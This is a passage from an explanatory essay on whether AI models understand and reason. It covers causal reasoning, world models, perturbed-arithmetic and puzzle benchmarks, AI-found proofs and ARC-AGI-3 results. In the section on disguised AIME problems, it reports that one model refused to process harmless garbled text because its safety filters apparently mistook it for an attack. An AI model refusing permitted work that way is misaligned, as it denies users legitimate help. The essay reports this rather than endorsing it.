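Philosophers have begun to use this kind of evidence to define understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that we usually treat a person's understanding as one thing with many effects. If someone can explain how an engine works, we expect them to be able to diagnose its faults too. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, like the two routes from Dallas to Austin. The model may therefore reach a correct answer through shortcuts, or give a wrong one because other mechanisms outweighed a sound method.

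Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that a model understands something when its internal circuitry is sound, is used reliably in the right cases, and controls the output. This account is model-based, but it also implies that the student who has Newton's law in their head and keeps misapplying it doesn't understand the law.

They think the question matters in practice. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't tell her whether the model is right this time. Its record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which she is still trying to identify. Knowing how the model reached its answer could settle the matter, but if circuit tracing gives useful insight into only a minority of prompts, she can't count on finding out.

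### Pearl's three levels

A doctor's questions are mostly about causes. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie sort such questions into three levels:

| Level | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing one thing tell us about another? | How often do patients who had treatment A recover? |
| Intervention | What happens if we do something? | How many would recover if we gave everyone treatment A? |
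| Counterfactual | What would have happened otherwise? | This patient had A and recovered. Would she have recovered with B? |

The difference between the first two levels can reverse a medical decision. These are the results of two treatments for kidney stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
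| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B has the better total, but A did better on both small and large stones. This can happen because doctors gave A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. To estimate what would happen if everyone had the same treatment, we weight each success rate by the share of all 700 patients with stones of that size. Small stones make up 357 of the 700, or 51%, and large ones make up 49%. Writing $do(A)$ for giving everyone treatment A, we get

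$P(\text{success} \mid do(A)) = 0.51 \times 0.931 + 0.49 \times 0.730 \approx 0.833$

$P(\text{success} \mid do(B)) = 0.51 \times 0.867 + 0.49 \times 0.688 \approx 0.779$

A is now about five points ahead, up from about five points behind in the raw totals. This assumes that nothing else affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

We can't tell from the table alone whether to make this adjustment, because the table doesn't show what caused what. Suppose the same numbers came from a study in which doctors chose treatments by tossing a coin, and the rows recorded something the treatment itself changed, such as whether a patient's blood pressure was low or high afterwards. Adjusting for blood pressure could then remove part of the treatment's effect. The raw totals would be the right comparison, and they favour B.

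Experiments can answer questions about interventions, but they often can't settle counterfactuals. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. Both explanations fit the results, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only if the first is true.

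### Are language models stuck on the first level?

Pearl has long argued that machines that only find patterns in data cannot get beyond association. Pretraining looks like a clear case, because the model learns which tokens tend to follow which. A model trained only on tables of hospital results could not determine whether to adjust for stone size.

But besides records of what occurred together, text includes reports of trials in which doctors assigned treatments at random, and explanations of why a surgeon would choose one treatment for large stones. A model can learn about the results of interventions from these without carrying out any. The limit that Pearl describes applies to data about the patients alone, not to data that includes these reports and explanations.

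One reply, made in *Causal Parrots* (Matej Zečević and colleagues, 2023), is that such a model only repeats causal claims that people have already worked out. This is a good reason not to be impressed when a model gets the kidney-stone problem right, because the problem is a standard textbook example, but it doesn't show that a model can't discover a cause for itself.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate an expert that ran experiments and then used the results. When they let the agent act in new situations, it ran its own experiments and found causal links that had never appeared in its training data. The agent had learned from passive training how to gather information that the training data lacked.

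Current AI agents can also make interventions, for example by changing one line of a program and running it again. If the program always behaves the same way on the same input, the agent can also answer a counterfactual question by replaying the run with a single change, which a doctor can't do with a patient. So a system that learned by predicting text can go beyond association once it has tools. Without tools or background knowledge, neither a model nor a person can tell what causes what from a table of data alone.

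This does not show how well agents choose their experiments and interpret the results. Games with unstated rules are a good test of both, and GPT-6 Astra keeps symbolic notes on these games as it plays.

### LeCun's case for learning from the senses

The Othello model predicted tokens, and it had an internal board that it used to choose its moves, so LeCun's claim that models which predict tokens can't, in principle, have a world model is too strong. But a board with 64 squares is much simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun has a more plausible argument about how machines could learn to model the physical world.

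Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes, about as much as all the text used to train a very large language model. The estimate assumes about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry about two megabytes per second. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice and a child can clear a dinner table without special training, while robots have struggled with ordinary household jobs even as language models passed difficult exams.

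The byte comparison is weaker than it looks, because each moment of vision is very similar to the one before. Children who are blind from birth also learn a great deal about the world without visual data. A robot may fail because it has clumsy hands, poor sensors or too little practice, even if its world model is good.

There is better evidence that text leaves out things everyone knows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A person who can't see inside should believe it contains chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account. Pi and colleagues later found that many errors on such tests disappeared when the prompt spelled out what the change meant, for example that people can see what is in a transparent bag. The models could reason about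 beliefs but were missing this obvious fact. However, GPT-3.5 is a very old model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current ones.

LeCun proposed a different design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Suppose a machine watches a video of a tree in the wind. It can't predict the movement of every leaf, and if it tries to predict every pixel it will spend much of its effort on details that don't matter. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. In a simple form, it minimises

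$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E'(y) \rVert$

where $x$ is what the system sees now, $y$ is what it sees later, and $a$ is an action. $E$ and $E'$ turn the two views into summaries, and $P$ predicts the second summary from the first. The summaries can leave out the leaves and keep the tree. One danger is that the network turns every view into the same summary, which makes prediction perfect and useless, so designers have to add something to prevent this. To plan, the system predicts the results of various actions and chooses those that should bring it closest to its goal.

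In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The group then trained a version to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video. This version controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65% to 80%. This is a strong result for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple, and the researchers gave the model pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal.

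The group has also tested its models' understanding of physics by showing them pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for example, an object might vanish behind a screen. An earlier version, V-JEPA, picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, while models that predicted pixels and language models that accept video did little better than chance. Meta then released a harder test, IntPhys 2, with more varied and realistic scenes. People got nearly all of it right, but video models, including V-JEPA 2, scored close to chance. Predicting abstract summaries had taught the models some physics, but much of it did not carry over to the harder scenes. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models of this kind.

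## Do models reason, or repeat patterns from their training data?

Many critics suspect that language models' reasoning, like the physics that video models learned, carries over poorly to unfamiliar cases. They think a model that seems to work through a problem is really matching it to similar problems in its training data and copying the steps of their solutions.

The claim that models repeat patterns rather than reason is hard to test, because a general rule is also a pattern. Someone who adds 58 and 44 by carrying the one is repeating a pattern learned at school. The claim is testable only if it means that the patterns are narrow and tied to the wording, numbers or length of the examples the model saw. In that case, accuracy should fall when these details change but the logic stays the same. It should also fall steeply when a problem needs more steps than the examples did, and models should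 be unable to solve problems that nobody has solved before.

### An argument from 1988

The suspicion is much older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property of thought systematicity, and explained it by supposing that minds build thoughts out of parts, using rules that apply to any part of the right kind. A neural network has no such rules built in, so it could learn one of the two sentences without the other. If a network did turn out to be systematic, they argued, the explanation would be that it had come to implement a system of symbols.

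A network that implements rules can still reason with them, so for AGI it hardly matters whether the network or the rules get the credit. Researchers can test whether networks are systematic. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into actions, and found that a network which had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" couldn't carry out "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a small transformer on many small tasks, changing the meanings of the words from task to task. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did. Networks can evidently learn to be systematic, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

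### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple used school arithmetic to look for the same weakness in language models. They turned each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into a template that could produce 50 versions with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, which need more steps, and versions with an added clause that looks relevant but isn't.

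In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
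|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The two small open-weight models at the top behaved much as the pattern-matching claim predicts. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, handled the extra conditions and lost a lot of accuracy only when the problem contained an irrelevant clause.

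The drops in score when names and numbers are changed are weak evidence that models repeat patterns from their training data. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three points, so a gap of a few points could come from luck in the choice of the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a significance test that treated the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that this score is also a sample, and Mirzadeh's group accept that their results are not significant if it is treated as one.

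Chance can't explain the effect of the irrelevant clauses. Even o1-preview scored 15 points lower with them than it did on problems with new names and numbers. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the distracting clause, often didn't help. But some of the altered problems are debatable. In one, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The official answer ignores the donations, and a reader might fairly wonder why the question includes them. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the problems to people, so there is no human score for comparison. Another of o1-preview's mistakes is harder to excuse. Given today's prices and told that prices had been 10% lower last year, the model took 10% off today's bill.

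### Newer models on altered problems

Newer models have lost most of this weakness. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the versions with new names and numbers. It was slightly less accurate when it wrote Python code instead of working in words, probably because its arithmetic was already reliable and code doesn't help a model that has misread the question. Apple's altered problems have been public since 2024, so Haiku may have seen some of them in training.

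Kutakh left out the irrelevant clauses. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original problems. The scoring gave more weight to the most heavily altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out six months after GSM-Symbolic, scored 97% with the added text and 98% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 95% with it and 94% without. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%. The problems kept their original answers, so a model that had memorised them could pass. But GSM8K dates from 2021, so GPT-4o mini had the same chance to memorise it, and memory is unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

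All the models did badly on problems with an impossible premise. A made-up example is a farmer who gives away 12 of her 8 eggs. The three commercial models pointed out the impossibility only 7–8% of the time, and typically calculated an answer instead. This looks like the mechanical problem-solving that critics describe. The prompt asked for a final number, which encourages a model to supply one, but the same three models declined to answer over 90% of the time when a problem left out essential information.

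On harder mathematics, the leading models are again robust, unlike many open-weight ones. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students, in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag. When a disguise needed decoding, the prompt explained how. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two of the open-weight models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process the garbled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the text for an attack.

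Some disguises were unexpectedly hard. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the lines of text ran alternately forwards and backwards, but 65% when the text ran down one column and up the next. A person with a pencil would find the two about equally easy. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from decoding the text. Models receive text as a single line of tokens, which makes columns hard for them to follow.

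### The Illusion of Thinking

Arithmetic problems for schoolchildren never need very many steps. To study longer chains, another Apple team, which included several of the same researchers, used puzzles whose size they could adjust. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
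| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

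A larger *n* usually makes the solution longer without changing the basic rules, and a simulator can check every move. The researchers compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without long intermediate working: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds failed almost every time.

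As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more working, but close to this collapse they began to write less, even though most of them were well below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early in its working and then carried on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the solution late, and on hard ones it often settled on an early mistake and never recovered.

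Two more results suggest that the models weren't following a general procedure. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, although following a method should be easier than inventing one. Claude also made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that needs 11. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Their explanation is the narrow form of the pattern-matching claim, that success depends more on what was in the training data than on how long the solution is.

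### Could the models have written out the answers?

The paper attracted wide press coverage and a quick reply. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that many of the failures came from the design of the test.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. To move *n* disks, you move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

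$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so}\ M(n) = 2^n - 1$

Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. Lawsen first estimated five tokens a move, which makes the full list about 164,000 tokens long. Lawsen later checked with OpenAI's tokenizer and corrected the figure to ten, which makes it about 328,000. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for either total.

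| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 a move | Tokens at 10 a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 155 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 327,670 |

At ten tokens a move, the 13-disk solution exceeds these models' token limit, so their failures with 13 or more disks are not evidence about their reasoning. But they began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the full list of moves fits easily. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to models cutting long answers short even when there is room for them, and the comment cites one model that wrote that it was stopping to save space.

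The River Crossing test had a more obvious flaw. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds only three, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving versions that can't be solved.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program can be very short. In Python, for instance:

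```
def solve(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "->", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

A model that writes this program has expressed the whole method, which shows more than a list of moves would. But this is weak evidence against pattern matching, because many textbooks print the same program and the model may have remembered it.

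### The authors' answer

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that models usually made their first wrong move early. With eight disks, it came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space.

Other critics had blamed sampling. A model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it still collapsed, at eight disks rather than nine. With sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. On the use of programs, the researchers replied that they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning, which a program would hide, as software would in an exam on doing integrals by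 hand.

Removing the randomness doesn't remove ordinary mistakes, which can also build up over a long answer. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a steady rate of slips can make success fall abruptly. But a steady rate doesn't fit these results. Suppose that a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time and is equally likely to slip on every move. It should then solve the eight-disk puzzle about

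$0.95^{255/31} \approx 0.66$

of the time. Claude was nearly perfect at five disks and almost always failed at eight, so it must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle. That is a point in favour of Shojaee and colleagues.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, reported abrupt collapses in accuracy on nine puzzles among models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a model's accuracy should decline gradually as puzzles grow if it is genuinely reasoning, but collapse if it is matching patterns. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test. It raises the accuracy of a single move to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of disks, so the accuracy of a careful reasoner who made occasional slips would collapse too.

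### An independent rerun

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, yet the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often repeated the same loops of legal moves.

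River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the group used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across a pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but the solver only has to repeat the same procedure. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences of crossings work, and every crossing has to be exactly right. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

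The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) got much further with the Tower of Hanoi by organising the work differently. It gave every move to a separate agent, collected votes until one answer was far enough ahead, and threw out responses that showed signs of trouble. It completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so the model must have handled single moves well. Much of the system's skill came from the software that coordinated the agents, and that skill counts towards AGI if AGI is defined by what a whole system can do.

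Better-designed tests still found limits in the models of 2025. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated fresh problems, used a program to confirm that each had a solution, and left out any whose answer wouldn't fit in the model's output. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest set, which included Sudoku and logic puzzles. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8% when it had no tools. These models had trouble carrying out long or intricate procedures unaided. People might also have trouble listing 255 moves without touching a disk, but neither this study nor Apple's tested people.

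### Problems that nobody had solved

A model that could only copy the steps of known solutions would make no progress on a problem that had never been solved. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved many previously unsolved problems.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking the proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic.

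On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

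In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified this proof too, and that human experts have read and understood it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

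These results rule out the simplest form of the pattern-matching claim, because a model can't retrieve a proof that doesn't exist yet. They also meet the critics' own definitions of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define it as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from a starting state to a goal. A Lean-checked proof of an open conjecture is a sequence of valid logical steps to a novel goal.

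The systems no doubt recombined techniques from the mathematical literature, as mathematicians do, and Moshkovitz's remark suggests that at least one proof went further. If the claim that models repeat patterns from their training data allows for this much recombination, it no longer predicts that they will fail at anything in particular.

### Reliability on ordinary problems

The proofs don't show how reliable the systems are. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on about 9%. That is a very high rate for open research problems, and single prompts leave little room for people to steer the model towards an answer. But the published manuscripts cover only the successes, so readers can't tell whether the model's other attempts ended in an admission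 of failure or in a confident wrong proof.

A model's rate of mistakes matters much less in mathematics than in tasks such as reading a contract or planning a delivery route. A system with a proof checker can discard a hundred bad proofs and keep the good one, but those other tasks have no such filter.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey that Live Science reported on in April 2026, collects many mistakes that models make on simple tasks. It separates fundamental failures, which come from the design of the models and affect many tasks, from limitations in particular fields and from answers that change when the wording does. Fundamental failures should persist as models improve, while better training might remove sensitivity to wording. For example, GPT-4o mini's trouble with irrelevant sentences had largely disappeared in o4-mini. However, a collection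 of failures can't show how common they are, and this one appeared months before the autumn proofs.

The models that failed on Apple's puzzles are also much older than those that produced the proofs. But a single system could produce both results, just as a mathematician who can find a new proof may still lose their place when copying out a thousand moves.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they complained that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

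The declaration is mainly about mathematics, not about whether models understand the problems they solve. People value a famous problem largely because solving it has usually required new ideas that other mathematicians could learn and use. If a machine supplies a proof that nobody can follow, mathematicians have the answer without the ideas, which would be a loss even if the machine understood its proof perfectly. And experts could learn from the Aaronson-Ambainis proof whether or not the model that found it understood anything.

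A person who proves a hard theorem almost certainly understands the concepts in it. The same may not be true of models, which can define a concept correctly and then misuse it. But a new proof is much better evidence of understanding than a definition, because it has to use many concepts correctly together, and Lean checks every use.

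## Can models work out the rules of an unfamiliar situation?

A mathematician working on an open conjecture knows the rules of proof and what would count as success. People often have to act without knowing either. Someone given an unfamiliar gadget without instructions presses a few buttons, sees what happens and works out what it is for. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, considers this kind of learning the core of intelligence. In March 2026 his organisation released a set of games to test it. The best AI models scored below 1% at first, but by September one had scored 99.9%.

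### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we know how it got that skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and then beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

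Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula has many terms, but the main idea is

$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over many tasks of}\ \dfrac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$

Prior knowledge is what the system knew about the task before it started, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose three programs become equally good at a new card game, and the difficulty is 1 for each. In made-up units, the results might be:

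| Program | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 1 / 100 = 0.01 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 1 / 25 = 0.04 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 1 / 100 = 0.01 |

By this measure, B is four times as intelligent as A because it needed much less practice. C needed no practice, but only because its programmers had built in the strategy, so it scores no higher than A. If A had practised every situation in the test, the test's difficulty would count as zero and A would score zero, however well it played.

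Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them using the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. ARC is a practical substitute. Its puzzles need only "core knowledge" that young children have, such as the idea that objects persist, and each puzzle gives only a few examples. If test-takers start with similar knowledge and see the same examples, a higher score suggests higher intelligence. But it is hard to ensure that a model trained on much of the web starts with similar knowledge.

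### How models caught up on the first two versions

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were meant to isolate the ability to infer a new rule from a few examples. People need about 30 seconds for each puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. In 2020 the winner of the first contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

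Language models scored poorly for years, even as they grew much larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Contest entries reached 53.5% that year with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize concluded that computation during the test had let models adapt in a way that pretraining alone had not.

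ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer reasoning, such as combining several rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve each puzzle. Reasoning models at first scored below 10%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry had reached 24% by November, at $0.20 a puzzle. A month later the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026*. Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

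Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that companies have trained their models on ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and wrote in its working that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code.

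That shows familiarity with the format, but not with the answers to private puzzles. Even so, under Chollet's formula, solving new puzzles earns less credit after practice on similar ones. A model can also produce a correct grid without fully understanding the rule. PotARCin found models that solved a puzzle but couldn't use its rule in other ways.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The model sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model is told in the prompt that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not how to win or what the keys do. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

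The foundation wanted to test four abilities together: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. In a made-up example, a player tries the keys and finds that one slides a red block left. After a few more moves, the player infers that blocks slide until they hit a wall. Some grey cells have the same shape as the block, so the player guesses that the aim is to cover them, then plans a route. The next level adds something new, such as a second block that moves in the opposite direction.

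The designers checked pairs of games to keep them from resembling each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also built the private games to differ from the public ones, because they thought similarity had made the earlier versions easier to train for.

The score depends on the number of actions, which serves as a measure of how much experience the player needed. If a typical successful person takes $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

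$S = \left(\dfrac{h}{a}\right)^2$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and the evaluators stop the run there. Beating the person earns a small bonus, which can offset a low score on another level but can't raise the score for a game above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

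The squaring makes low scores hard to interpret, because a model that finished every level at half the human pace would score only 25%. But the scores at launch were low even allowing for this. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial, and a model that finished only the tutorials, at the human pace, would score about 7% on five-level games. These models must therefore have failed most of the tutorials or wasted many actions on them.

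### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) contrasted these results with a human score of 100%, which means that at least two people finished each game, out of ten or more members of the public who tried it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so a typical person would score far below 100%.

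In April 2026 the foundation also changed the human baseline, which had been the second-best player on each level. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve, so the baseline partly reflected luck. The foundation switched to the median player and allowed a bonus for beating that player. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point, so the change doesn't explain the later leap. It did make "better than human" a weaker claim, although the median excludes people who never finished the level.

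### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Progress was slow at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%.

GPT-6 Astra arrived in September. The foundation ran it at six levels of reasoning effort with two different harnesses, on 55 private games that it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

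| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

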